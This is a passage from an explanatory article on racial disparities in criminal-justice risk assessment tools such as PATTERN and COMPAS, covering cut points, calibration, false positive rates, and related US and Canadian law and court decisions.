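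The remedy depends on whether the data are distorted. If they are and nobody can correct them, Mayson thinks that they should not be used for prediction, and that predicting "any arrest" because it is easy to measure is unacceptable. If the data are sound, adjusting the tool to ignore a real difference will make it miss more of the crimes that Black people commit. Since most crime occurs within racial groups, the victims will mostly be Black.

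Skeem and Lowenkamp believe that racial differences in violent arrests reflect differences in offending. Mayson takes no position on whether they are right. They dispute how much of the past difference is unfair, but they don't refute the claim that prediction reproduces it. The unfair share could vary by offense, so a tool that predicts arrest for any offense could combine distortion and real differences in a single score.

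A second reply is that agencies can choose a better outcome to predict. Mayson agrees that this is the most direct remedy for distortion but warns that it can be extremely difficult. Changing the outcome also may not narrow the racial gap in labels. Among men released from federal prison in 2019, the recorded difference between Black and white men was much larger for violent arrests than for general recidivism, so switching to violent arrests would mean predicting an outcome that differs more by race.

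### Counting convictions instead of arrests

Another option is to count a person as a recidivist only after a new conviction. This leaves out arrests that prosecutors drop or courts reject, so it should help if police more often arrest Black people on weak evidence, but it still misses offenses for which police arrested nobody. In the invented county, if 60 percent of arrests in each group led to a conviction, the reconviction rates would be 7.2 percent for F and 10.8 percent for G, and G's rate would still be 1.5 times F's. If courts convicted in 60 percent of F's cases, they would have to convict in only 40 percent of G's for the reconviction rates to be equal. Zilka and colleagues also expect racial disparities between arrest and conviction, which could widen the gap.

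Changing the outcome from arrest to conviction also does not change a tool's inputs. OGRS3 predicts reconviction, but it scores people on their criminal records, so the added offenses still widened its racial gap from 0.54 to 4.47 points in Harris County. In California's pilot counties, among people with the same PSA new-arrest score, conviction rates differed by race in the same direction as arrest rates.

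The Federal Bureau of Prisons has been exploring reconviction as a measure of recidivism since September 2023, when *FBOP Partners with UC Berkeley* (2023) announced the "Recidivism Coding Project." The bureau's research office would work with data science professors and students at the University of California, Berkeley. The bureau wanted to become the first part of the Justice Department to look beyond rearrest when analyzing criminal histories for recidivism. The announcement presented the project as a response to calls for better measures and did not mention race.

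The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2024) later connected the project to the racial differences in PATTERN, stating that a reconviction measure "may mitigate some portion" of the tool's differential prediction. It also warned that conviction data are complicated to extract and verify and would take time to assess. Two months later, the National Institute of Justice did not know when the data would be ready. The institute added that some differences between groups may remain even after researchers correct every bias in the data.

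The project had produced no usable measure by January 2026. Researchers were still assessing whether they could obtain reconviction data to use in place of rearrest data, and GAO reported that it was too soon to tell. The department had described the project's progress in 2024 in its annual report to Congress on the First Step Act, which is separate from the yearly review of PATTERN. The Attorney General's duty to send that report expired in 2025. GAO recommended that Congress consider extending the duty, but as of March 2026 GAO listed no action by Congress.

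## Changing the label shares or the consequences of a label

Getting better data on offending could take years. An agency can change its label shares much sooner by moving the cut points or rebuilding the score. It can also keep the labels and change what happens to the people who get them. Federal officials moved PATTERN's cut points in 2022, and researchers have tried the other changes on past data.

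### PATTERN's new cut points

The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes how the reviewers set the cut points, the scores where each label starts, when they rebuilt PATTERN as version 1.3. They chose cut points that would keep each label about as common as on version 1.2, with about the same recidivism rate. The original developers had described their cut points as multiples of the overall recidivism rate, with the high label, for example, starting at 1.5 times that rate. But those multiples changed between versions while the label shares hardly changed, so the reviewers inferred that the developers had started from the shares and worked back to the multiples.

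The attorney general replaced the general tools' cut points in April 2022, before the Bureau of Prisons began using version 1.3:

| Label | Men: old | Men: new | Women: old | Women: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 11 or less | 5 or less | 10 or less | 7 or less |
| Low | 12–32 | 6–39 | 11–34 | 8–38 |
| Medium | 33–44 | 40–54 | 35–51 | 39–52 |
| High | 45 or more | 55 or more | 52 or more | 53 or more |

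In its annual report that month, the U.S. Department of Justice gave three goals: to let more people earn time credits, to reduce racial disparities and to protect public safety. Most of the practical effect comes from moving the line between low and medium, which determines who can earn the extra time credits. For men, that line moved up seven points, so those who scored 33 to 39 went from medium to low. The minimum label became harder to get, but this does not affect credits.

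The department estimated the effect by applying both sets of cut points to people released in fiscal years 2016 and 2017. The table shows the share of each group with a minimum or low label on the general tool.

| Group | Men: old | Men: new | Women: old | Women: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55.7% | 65.2% | 79.0% | 83.7% |
| Black | 31.7% | 43.1% | 73.9% | 79.4% |
| Hispanic | 51.0% | 64.4% | 81.9% | 86.6% |
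| Native American | 21.7% | 33.8% | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Asian | 70.0% | 78.9% | 91.1% | 93.0% |
| Everyone | 44.0% | 55.2% | 78.3% | 83.2% |

The department emphasized that the number of Black men with the lower labels would grow by 36 percent, compared with 17 percent for white men. Most of that difference is because Black men started from a smaller share. Their share would rise by 11.4 percentage points and white men's by 9.5, narrowing the gap only from 24.0 to 22.1 points. Hispanic men would gain the most, and their share would nearly match that of white men.

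The department's table also shows the ratio of the white share labeled low to the Black share falling from 1.76 to 1.42. The first figure matches the shares in the table, but the second does not, since 65.2 divided by 43.1 is 1.51. The ratio for the less favorable labels rose instead. Black men were 1.54 times as likely as white men to be labeled medium or high under the old cut points and 1.64 times as likely under the new ones. The ratios moved in opposite directions because the new cut points shifted similar shares of white and Black men from medium or high to low.

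The change also put riskier men under the low label. With the new cut points, 28.1 percent of men labeled minimum or low reoffended within three years. The institute's recidivism figures for each race imply a rate of about 23 percent under the old cut points, so roughly half of the men who moved from medium to low must have reoffended. The department considered the new rate consistent with public safety.

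It left the cut points of the violent tools unchanged as a safeguard. If the two tools give a person different labels, the higher one counts. This rule rarely mattered under the old cut points. Among men released in 2014 and 2015, only 1.1 percent had a lower-risk label on the general tool and a higher-risk one on the violent tool. The institute's 2024 review, which covered people released in fiscal 2019, used the new cut points. About 52 percent of the men had a minimum or low label on the general tool and 47.5 percent had one on both tools, so the share with a lower-risk label on the general tool alone had risen to about 4.5 percent. Some of the men who moved to a low label on the general tool therefore still counted as higher risk.

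### The bias the new cut points left in place

The attorney general changed which label goes with each score and left the scoring itself unchanged. The institute tests for predictive bias by comparing people with the same score, so the choice of cut points doesn't affect its results. Among men released in fiscal 2017, Black men reoffended about 3 percentage points less often than white men with the same general score, and Native American men about 14 points more often. A Black man and a white man who both score 36 now get the low label instead of the medium one, but the difference in their chances of reoffending is the same as before.

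The department acknowledged that its change "will not directly correct" the bias, but it expected some relief for people who moved into the lower labels. This is partly right for Black men, because fewer of those whose risk the tool overstates now have a label that makes them lose credits. But white men with the same scores also moved. The tool understated Native American men's risk, and a more generous cut point gives the low label to more of them.

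The overprediction persisted. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), the institute consulted eight outside experts about remedies, including Skeem, Lowenkamp and Mayson, and the Justice Department heard from advocates and researchers at two meetings. Some participants proposed changing the score itself, for instance by giving convictions less weight as they age. This would change how the tool scores criminal history, which accounts for half the gap between Black and white men's scores. The American Civil Liberties Union argued in a public comment that nobody could settle whether PATTERN was fair until the department had dealt with errors in the tool, its inputs and its definition of recidivism.

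### A different cut point for each group

An agency that wanted equal label shares could get them by setting a separate cut point for each racial group. Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, give the example of a tool that labels white defendants high risk at a score of 6 or higher and Black defendants only at 8 or higher. A designer can choose cut points that equalize label shares or false positive rates, whichever seems more important.

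Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, worked out how using different cut points for different racial groups would affect crime. They assumed that judges can detain a fixed number of people and want to prevent as much crime as possible. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the best rule is a single cut point for everyone. If the cut points differ, judges might detain someone from one group with a 35 percent chance of a violent arrest and release someone from another group with a 45 percent chance. Exchanging the two would keep the number of detained people the same and reduce the expected number of violent arrests by 0.1. Such exchanges remain possible until the cut points are equal.

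In the invented county from the first section, judges who detain everyone with the high label hold 200 people from group A and 300 from group B, and 290 of the people they release have a new arrest. To detain equal shares of the two groups while still holding 500 people, they must release 50 people from B with the high label and detain 50 people from A with the moderate one. New arrests then rise to 305, about 5 percent more, and the number of detained people who would not have been arrested rises from 200 to 215. The false positive rates become nearly equal, going from 11 percent to 15.5 percent for A and from 18 percent to 14.9 percent for B.

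For Broward County, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that detaining Black and white defendants at equal rates would result in 9 percent more violent crime by released defendants than under the single cut point, and that 17 percent of the people detained would be low-risk. Both estimates assume that an arrest for violence means the same thing in each group.

That assumption can reverse the conclusion. In the invented county where police catch a larger proportion of group G's offenders than of group F's, the tool gives the high label to 500 people from F and 1,000 from G. In each group, 30 percent of the people with the high label have a new arrest, but 75 percent of those from F and 50 percent of those from G commit a new offense. Suppose the jail has room for 1,000. Judges who rely on arrest data see no difference between the groups and choose at random, so they detain about 333 people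 from F and 667 from G and prevent about 583 people from reoffending. If they detain 500 from each group, they prevent 625. Equal shares reduce crime here because people with the high label in F are more likely to reoffend than those in G, a difference that doesn't appear in the arrest data.

The case for statistical parity as a goal is strongest where recorded base rates differ by race mainly because of how police work, and weakest where offending itself differs. Mayson calls equalizing predictions superficial at best and counterproductive at worst, because the inequality lies in the events the tool predicts.

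Other objections don't depend on crime rates. Issues in Science and Technology's *What is "Fair"?* quotes a Stanford University team that argued that giving white people higher scores than equally risky Black defendants would violate equal treatment. Berk, Heidari and colleagues, in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, count at least six kinds of fairness and show that some of them conflict with each other and with accuracy. A designer who uses the same cut point for everyone is therefore also choosing one kind of fairness over others.

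### Giving the formula access to race

Race can also enter earlier, when a designer sets the weights of the items. Purves and Davis call this using separate "tracks". If an unstable home predicted arrest for white defendants but not for Black ones, the designer would count it only on the white track. In their example, a white defendant and a Black defendant have the same record, including two convictions for drug possession, and each has 6 points from other items. The white track adds two points per possession conviction and the Black track adds one, to allow for police targeting Black people in drug enforcement. The high label starts at 10 points, so the white defendant gets it with 10 and the Black defendant, with 8, does not.

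The legal scholar Deborah Hellman thinks separate tracks are easier to justify than separate cut points, because with tracks race affects only which other items are used, and its effect on any one person is remote. Purves and Davis reply with the two defendants above, whose labels differ only because of their race. They instead distinguish the two methods morally by their effects on each group. Moving the cut point in favor of Black defendants makes every white defendant worse off than under a common one, at least before anyone knows the scores. Tracks could in principle improve predictions for both groups, although some people in each would get a higher score. Purves and Davis doubt that separate cut points are fair but leave open whether using them is wrong.

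Skeem and Lowenkamp (2020), in *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism*, tested the idea on the PCRA, the federal probation tool. They used a matched sample of 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision and took arrest for a violent crime as the outcome. They compared three strategies:

- **Omitting race.** The formula never receives it, so items that differ by race can absorb part of its effect.
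- **Blinding the effects of race.** The usual method is to include race while estimating the weights, so that other items don't absorb its effect, and then to score everyone as if they were of the same race.
- **Including race.** The formula uses it to calculate the score.

The resulting scores all predicted violent arrest about equally well, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.72, but their correlation with race ranged from 0.00 to 0.21. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.21 corresponds to a gap of about 0.43 standard deviations, which is wider than the 0.34 Skeem and Lowenkamp found on the PCRA in 2016. A correlation of 0.00 means there is no average gap, so a designer could remove the whole average difference between Black and white scores and lose at most about 0.01 of AUC. The small loss makes sense because race by itself barely predicted violent arrest in the 2016 study.

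Closing the gap makes the score less well calibrated. In 2016, 9 percent of the Black people and 6 percent of the white people had a violent arrest. A score with the same average for both groups would imply a rate of about 7.5 percent for each, understating the recorded rate for Black people and overstating it for white people. Skeem and Lowenkamp describe a trade-off between equal positive predictive values and equal false positive rates across their versions, which follows from Chouldechova's relation when base rates differ.

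They report that including race can maximize calibration and minimize the imbalance in error rates. One score can't do both perfectly, for the same reason, and the two aims can require opposite changes to Black people's scores. On the 2016 PCRA, Black people were arrested for violence somewhat more often than white people with the same score, so using race to improve calibration would raise their scores, while using it to equalize false positive rates would lower them. On PATTERN's general tool for men, the bias ran the other way, so better calibration would lower Black men's scores.

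Tracks also need stable differences between groups, which were hard to find in Indiana. A designer who relied on the 2020 study by Lowder and colleagues would have given a recent move and repeated jail stays less weight on the track for Black people. The twelve-county data two years later no longer supported those lower weights.

### A research tool for New York City

In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Picard, Watkins and colleagues asked what would happen if judges detained people based directly on their risk labels. The Center for Court Innovation, a New York nonprofit, published the study in 2019. The researchers built a tool purely for research, which no New York court used, and applied it to more than 175,000 Black, Hispanic and white people arrested in New York City in 2015.

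The tool scores people from 0 to 43 points on nine factors covering criminal history, the current charge, age and sex. A 19-year-old gets 14 points for age, and someone over 60 gets none. The researchers defined five labels and then merged the top two, moderate-high and high, because they expected people with either label to face the harshest conditions. They published every row in the table except the fourth, which can be calculated from their counts.

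| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 86,227 | 64,109 | 25,117 |
| New arrest within two years | 43% | 34% | 26% |
| Labeled high risk (top two labels) | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| New arrest among those labeled high risk | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 23% | 17% | 10% |

The results resemble Broward's. Black defendants got the high-risk label twice as often as white defendants, and their false positive rate was more than twice as high, although the label did not overstate their chance of arrest relative to white defendants'. The AUC was 0.72 for both Black and white defendants and 0.74 for Hispanic defendants. Picard and colleagues attribute the gap in labels to the difference in base rates and don't regard it as evidence that the tool was biased.

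The two-year window makes the false positive rates hard to apply to bail. Most cases in the city ended within a year, and only 36 percent of the people who were rearrested were rearrested while their case was open. If the researchers had counted only those arrests, many of the high-risk labels counted as correct would have become false positives.

### When a coarse label misleads

In the middle of the New York scale, the same label corresponded to different rates of new arrest across groups. Among people labeled moderate, 39 percent of Black, 33 percent of Hispanic and 26 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. A label that covers several scores can produce such a gap even when every score is perfectly calibrated, so the gap alone does not establish predictive bias.

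Suppose that a low label covers scores 1 to 4, and that 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of people with those scores have a new arrest, whatever their group. The two groups are spread differently over the four scores:

| Score | New arrest, both groups | Share of group H's low labels | Share of group J's low labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 30% |
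| 4 | 40% | 10% | 40% |

For H the average is 4 + 6 + 6 + 4, or 20 percent. For J it is 1 + 4 + 9 + 16, or 30 percent. A study that compared the groups by label would report that "low" understates J's risk by 10 points, though no one's score understates their risk. Groups with higher scores overall usually have higher scores within each label, so this effect tends to make labels look too lenient toward them. Merging PATTERN's minimum and low labels made the combined label look too lenient toward Black men in the same way.

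The remedy is to compare people with the same score, as the regression test does. Han and colleagues did this for Broward's low label, and the gap persisted, so coarse labels were not the whole explanation there. They probably aren't the whole explanation in New York either. The moderate label covers only the scores from 13 to 16, and the arrest rates of the neighboring labels suggest that each extra point on the score adds 3 to 5 percentage points. Differences in score alone could produce a gap of 13 percentage points only if nearly all the white defendants with the label scored 13 and nearly all the Black defendants scored 16.

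### From labels to detention

Picard and colleagues then compared rules for deciding whom to detain. The figures are the share of each group jailed before trial. The top row shows the results of actual bail decisions in 2015, and the other rows are simulations that assume judges always follow the rule.

| Rule | Black | Hispanic | White | Black share ÷ white share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions in 2015 | 31% | 25% | 22% | 1.4 |
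| Detain the top two labels | 37% | 29% | 18% | 2.1 |
| Detain only the top label | 22% | 16% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Detain anyone charged with a violent felony or domestic violence | 21% | 19% | 15% | 1.4 |
| Detain people with such a charge and one of the top two labels | 13% | 14% | 13% | 1.0 |

Detaining only people with the top label would have led to lower detention rates for all three groups than the judges' decisions did. False positive rates would have fallen to 10 percent for Black, 7 percent for Hispanic and 3 percent for white defendants. But white defendants would have gained most, and the gap between Black and white detention rates would have widened from 9 points to 12, raising the ratio from 1.4 to 2.2. Whether the rule is an improvement depends on whether one gives more weight to the Black defendants kept out of jail, about 9 in every 100, or to the wider gap.

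Picard and colleagues recommend the last rule. By their figures, it would halve detention and nearly eliminate the racial gap. This result has drawn attention as a way out of the dispute over fairness, but the published numbers behind it conflict with one another.

The rule detains only some of the people with the top two labels, so its false positive rate for any group can't exceed the rate from detaining everyone with those labels. For white defendants that rate is 10 percent, but the study reports 14 percent for the rule. The detention rates also look wrong. Only 15 percent of white defendants had one of the listed charges. For the rule to detain 13 percent of white defendants, almost nine in ten of those with a listed charge would need one of the top two labels, but only 18 percent of white defendants overall had one.

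If those labels were as common among people with the listed charges as among everyone else, the rule would detain about 8 percent of Black defendants and 3 percent of white defendants. Detention would fall sharply, but the rate for Black defendants would be nearly three times the rate for white defendants. A stricter variant, which the researchers mention only in a note, fits this pattern. It detains the 3.1 percent of defendants who have both a violent charge and the top label. Its false positive rates are 2.4 percent for Black defendants and 0.4 percent for white defendants, a difference of two points and a ratio of six. The finding that a rule based on both charge and risk removes the racial gap needs checking against the original data before anyone relies on it.

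Picard and colleagues rejected separate thresholds for each race as "a cure worse than the disease". Courts would have to decide each defendant's race, and the practice would probably face a constitutional challenge.

The simulations assume that judges obey the tool, which real judges often don't. In *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Slobogin (2023) argues that they usually should, because a well-validated tool's results are more likely to be accurate than a judge's own decision. Slobogin expects this to reduce detention considerably without producing racially disparate results. The New York figures support that expectation only for some cut points. Detaining exactly the defendants with the top two labels would have raised detention from about 27 to 31 percent and doubled the gap in detention between Black and white defendants.

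### The Pretrial Justice Institute's reversal

The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American organization that campaigns to change the bail system, promoted risk tools for years before calling in 2020 for courts to stop using them. Its paper *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) cites the New York false positive rates of 23, 17 and 10 percent as proof that high-risk labels are biased against Black people.

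Those figures don't support that argument. The institute cites them in a passage about predicting violence, but they measure arrests for any offense over two years and come from a tool that no court had used. The institute also omits the base rates and the arrest rates within the label, which show that "high risk" meant about the same for each group. Picard and colleagues concluded from the same data that the disparities were a real concern but not a reason to abandon risk tools.

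The institute's stronger arguments concern what the labels mean and what goes into them. It points out that cut points are artificial. The researchers who built a tool may set them, or a local committee may negotiate them to suit its tolerance for risk or the capacity of its jail. In the institute's comparison of tools, 4.6 percent of people in the highest category of the federal courts' pretrial tool missed court, compared with 49 percent in the highest category of Colorado's tool, so a judge learns very little from knowing only that a defendant is in the top category.

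It also describes how some items reflect racial differences in the way courts treat people. In San Francisco, cases took an average of 90 days to finish for Black defendants and 77.5 days for white defendants. Because their cases stay open longer, Black defendants are more likely to get points for a pending charge if police arrest them again. No choice of cut point corrects this, because the extra points are already in the score.

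Desmarais, Monahan and Austin drafted an open letter in reply, which 19 other scholars endorsed, including Skeem, Lowenkamp, Mayson and Slobogin. In the article that grew out of it, Desmarais and colleagues accept that any assessment based on official records will contain some bias. But they say that judges use the same records, often for only a few minutes per case, and that bail laws would still require judges to weigh criminal history without the tools. They therefore think the proper comparison is between decisions made with a tool and decisions made without one. They cite studies in which detention fell after judges began to use a tool's results, and they argue that a formula is easier to inspect and repair than a judge's habits.

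This is a good answer to the New York false positive rates, because judges there had detained 21 percent of the Black defendants who had no new arrest, close to the 23 percent that the tool's top two labels would have included. It answers the racial gap less well, because that gap was narrower under the judges. The letter's supporters also disagree about how much power a label should have. Desmarais and colleagues write that a tool should never be the only basis for a release decision, while Slobogin would let its results decide most cases.

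The institute and Desmarais and colleagues both support a law that allows detention for very few people, and only after a full hearing. They disagree about whether a tool should be used at all once the law has narrowed the group. In New York, a rule based on the charge alone would have detained 19 percent of defendants. The false positive rate in each racial group was almost the same as the detention rate, so people who were later rearrested would have been no more likely to be in jail than people who were not. The charge reflects how serious the alleged crime was, but it did not help predict who would be rearrested.

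## What statutes and courts ask about racial differences in labels

Legislators and judges have made rules about both sets of figures in a table of risk labels by race, the label shares and the outcome rates within each label. A tool can violate one kind of rule and satisfy the other. In the invented county with groups A and B, the label shares differ but the outcome rates match, so the tool would violate only a rule against unequal shares. In the one with groups C and D, the shares match but the outcome rates differ, so the tool would violate only a rule against unequal outcome rates.

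### The First Step Act

The U.S. *First Step Act of 2018* requires the attorney general to review and validate the federal prison risk tool every year and publish the results. The review must compare the reoffending rates of "similarly classified" prisoners and identify "unwarranted disparities", including those between demographic groups. The attorney general must then revise the tool so that the disparities "are reduced to the greatest extent possible".

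The provision on "unwarranted disparities" compares the recidivism rates of people who already have the same classification. That comparison reveals predictive bias, so the provision is close to a demand for calibration. Quoted alone, the phrase could mean gaps in labels, but the provision does not require equal label shares, even though labels affect how fast prisoners earn time credits. The Act also directs that people with similar risk levels live together where practicable.

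"Similarly classified" could mean people with the same label or people with the same score. Elsewhere, the Act requires the tool to classify each prisoner as minimum, low, medium or high risk, which suggests the first meaning. The National Institute of Justice tests for bias among people with the same score. The two readings can give different answers when a label covers several scores, as it did for the invented groups H and J. If the Act means people with the same label, the attorney general would have to reduce a disparity among them even if none exists among people with the same score. The readings agree for Black and white men on PATTERN's general tool, since Black men reoffended less often than white men with the same label or the same score.

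Congress did not define "unwarranted" either. The word implies that some disparities are acceptable, and the attorney general has to decide whether, for example, a gap that comes from uneven policing after release is acceptable.

In 2022, the Justice Department changed PATTERN's cut points to reduce racial disparities in who got the lower labels, though the provision does not require this. The change did not affect racial differences in recidivism at the same score.

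Two other provisions concern whether prisoners can change their labels. The annual review must check that the tool relies on indicators that can reasonably change in prison, and prisoners at every risk level must have "a meaningful opportunity to reduce their classification". Neither provision mentions race, but both bear on it because most of the gap between Black and white men's general scores comes from criminal history and age, which prisoners cannot improve by effort.

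The Act sets no end date for the annual validation, but the August 2024 review was still the most recent when GAO reported in January 2026.

### California's Senate Bill 36

California's *Senate Bill No. 36* (2019), which the governor approved on October 8, requires local agencies that use a pretrial risk tool to validate it at least every three years. They must use the newest local data or, if that is unavailable, data from a similar place in California. They must measure how accurately the tool assesses the risk that a person will miss a court date or commit a new offense before the case ends. They must also measure "any disparate effect or bias" by gender, race or ethnicity. The law sets no limit on disparate effect or bias and defines neither term, but "disparate effect" probably covers differences in the share of each group given a label, and "bias" probably covers errors in prediction.

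An earlier draft of the California law was much stricter. It counted a tool as validated only if scientific methods had shown that the tool assessed risk accurately and would "minimize disparate impact" by race and several other characteristics, including age and economic circumstances. The legislature later replaced "minimize" with a duty to measure, so under the enacted law a county can validate a tool that has a large, avoidable racial gap as long as it measures the gap.

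Agencies must also publish the tool's items, scoring, weights and validation studies, and may only choose a tool that allows this. That would exclude a tool whose maker keeps the weights secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS.

A second set of duties falls on the Judicial Council, which runs California's court administration and must publish a report every year. The law lists the figures it has to include:

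| Figure | By race | By risk level | By race within each risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assessed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Released people who appeared in court | No | Yes | No |
| Released people with no new charge | No | Yes | No |
| The tool's predictive accuracy | Yes | No | No |

The first row gives the share of each racial group that receives each label. The list requires outcome rates for each label only for all groups combined, so they can't show whether a label corresponds to the same outcome rate for each group. The council could report those rates by race under "predictive accuracy", but it could also satisfy that item with an AUC for each group, which measures only how well the tool ranks people by risk.

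If the county with groups C and D published only these figures, readers would see identical label shares for the two groups. With groups of equal size, the combined arrest rates would be 12.5, 30 and 52.5 percent for the three labels, and the AUCs would be 0.75 for C and 0.66 for D. Readers could tell that the tool works less well for D, but not that the low label makes people in D look safer than they are or that the high label is weaker grounds for detaining them.

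The council's validation studies went beyond the annual list by comparing outcomes by race at the same score. Only two of the four tools had large enough samples for this, even though the law's definition of validation includes a test by race. The Judicial Council of California's web page on the law, *Pretrial Release*, gives the first validation deadline as July 1, 2021, but the law as enacted set it at January 1 of that year.

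The law also set a July 2022 deadline for recommendations on reducing bias. The Judicial Council of California made them in *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023), a report on 16 pilot projects for which the legislature had set aside $75 million. The council acknowledged "calibration issues" in some tools, but its four recommendations were general. It advised officials to look for bias at every stage, work together, and pay for better data and for research on adjusting the tools. Each county was to work out its own remedy. The council could not tell whether the projects had reduced or increased bias overall, because the pandemic began at about the same time and changed who was arrested and booked into jail.

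### Loomis and the written warning

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, filed on July 13, 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a trial judge could consider a COMPAS score at sentencing. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned this, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation.

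Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because he could not check its secret formula, the score described a group instead of him, and it took gender into account. Because he made no equal protection claim, the court did not decide whether a racial gap in labels is unconstitutional, and race came up only as evidence about the tool's accuracy.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely be supervised in the community, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must carry a written warning with five cautions:

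- Northpointe has not disclosed how it weights the factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores "disproportionately classify minority offenders as having a higher risk of recidivism".
- The tool compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it in Wisconsin.
- Northpointe designed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

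The caution about race does not explain what "disproportionately" is relative to. It could mean that a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants get the high label, which was true in the Broward records (28 percent against 11 percent). It could also mean that Black defendants get higher labels than their later arrests would warrant. On that reading the same records point the other way, because Black defendants with a given label were arrested at least as often as white defendants with that label. A judge could easily read the caution in the second sense and discount a Black defendant's high label because of evidence for the first. The caution also gives no figures, so the judge cannot know how much to discount the score.

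The Wisconsin Supreme Court's judgment also cites studies from some states that found COMPAS predicted recidivism better for white people than for Black people. Lowder and colleagues later found the same problem with Indiana's tool. The court left this finding out of the required warning, although it might have helped more than the evidence the warning included. The court did want the warning updated as new data became available.

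Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Abrahamson called their refusal to accept a brief from Northpointe a mistake. Loomis kept his sentence because the trial judge said it would have been the same without the score.

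### Label shares as proof of discrimination

If Loomis had claimed that racial gaps in COMPAS labels violated equal protection, he would probably have lost. In Washington v. Davis (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C., had failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a racial difference in results does not by itself violate the Constitution, and that the challenger must also prove a discriminatory purpose.

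The Court applied this rule to sentencing in McCleskey v. Kemp (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man whom Georgia had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases. The study adjusted for 39 nonracial factors and found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black. The Court assumed that the study was valid but upheld the sentence by five votes to four, because McCleskey had not proved that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

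Raw label shares are weaker evidence than this because they include no adjustment. However, part of the Court's reasoning applies poorly to risk tools. The justices doubted that statistics about many cases could explain the decision of one jury, since each jury is unique and weighs countless factors. A risk tool applies the same formula to everyone, so statistics about its labels describe the rule that produced each person's label.

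A challenger would still have to show why officials adopted the rule. McCleskey also attacked Georgia's death penalty law itself, and the Court required proof that legislators had passed or kept it because of its racial effect, not merely in spite of it. An agency that reads a validation study with a wide racial gap in labels and keeps the tool because it predicts well would probably pass this test. A tool that openly used race would face a much harder test, because American courts apply strict scrutiny to government rules that classify people by race. So an agency may take a greater constitutional risk by closing a gap with separate cut points for each race than by leaving it.

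Some civil rights laws do not require proof of purpose. Under disparate-impact doctrine, which the Court first applied to job requirements in 1971, a case has three steps:

1. The challenger shows that a practice affects one group more than another.
2. The defendant shows a legitimate need for the practice.
3. The challenger can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the need with a smaller gap.

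For a risk tool, the first step uses the label shares. In the county with groups A and B, the challenger would show that B gets the high label 1.5 times as often. The county would reply that the outcome rates are the same for both groups at every label. The challenger would then need a different tool that predicts about as well with a narrower gap, which the testing Standards also advise agencies to look for. The challenger could cite Skeem and Lowenkamp's reweighted versions of the PCRA, some of which narrowed the racial gap with little loss of accuracy.

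Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal statute against racial discrimination in criminal justice. It applies to programs that receive federal money, including many state and county courts, jails and probation departments. It does not apply to federal agencies' own programs, such as the Bureau of Prisons' use of the risk tool PATTERN. The statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, but for decades Justice Department regulations under it also prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect. In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), the Supreme Court held that private people cannot sue to enforce such regulations. After that, a defendant whose only evidence was a racial difference in labels had to rely on the federal government to enforce the regulations.

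On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December, the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations.

The executive order did not remove the First Step Act's requirement to compare recidivism rates, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. That requirement is also not a disparate-impact rule, since the comparison is between people with the same classification. The order also does not affect state laws such as California's Racial Justice Act of 2020, which lets defendants challenge charges and sentences with statistics and without proof of intent, as McCleskey could not.

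### Ewert and the duty to check

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada, had much less evidence than McCleskey. Canada's federal prison service had used five tools to assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. The developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert complained in April 2000, and the service admitted it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners. It promised to get an independent opinion but never did.

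The trial judge relied on Stephen Hart, a psychologist who testified that the tools were more likely than not to work differently for Indigenous people to some degree. Hart could not say whether the bias was small enough to tolerate or "profound and intolerable".

In *Ewert v. Canada*, decided on June 13, 2018, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Ewert on one point. A statute requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this was a duty to keep good records, and two of the nine judges agreed. The other seven held that a risk score is information about a prisoner, so the service must take reasonable steps to find out whether the score is accurate.

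Ewert had to show only that the service had reason to doubt the tools and had done nothing about it. The court below had required him to prove that the tools were wrong. To keep using the tools, the service would at least have to study whether, and how much, they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to stop using them for those prisoners or change how it used them.

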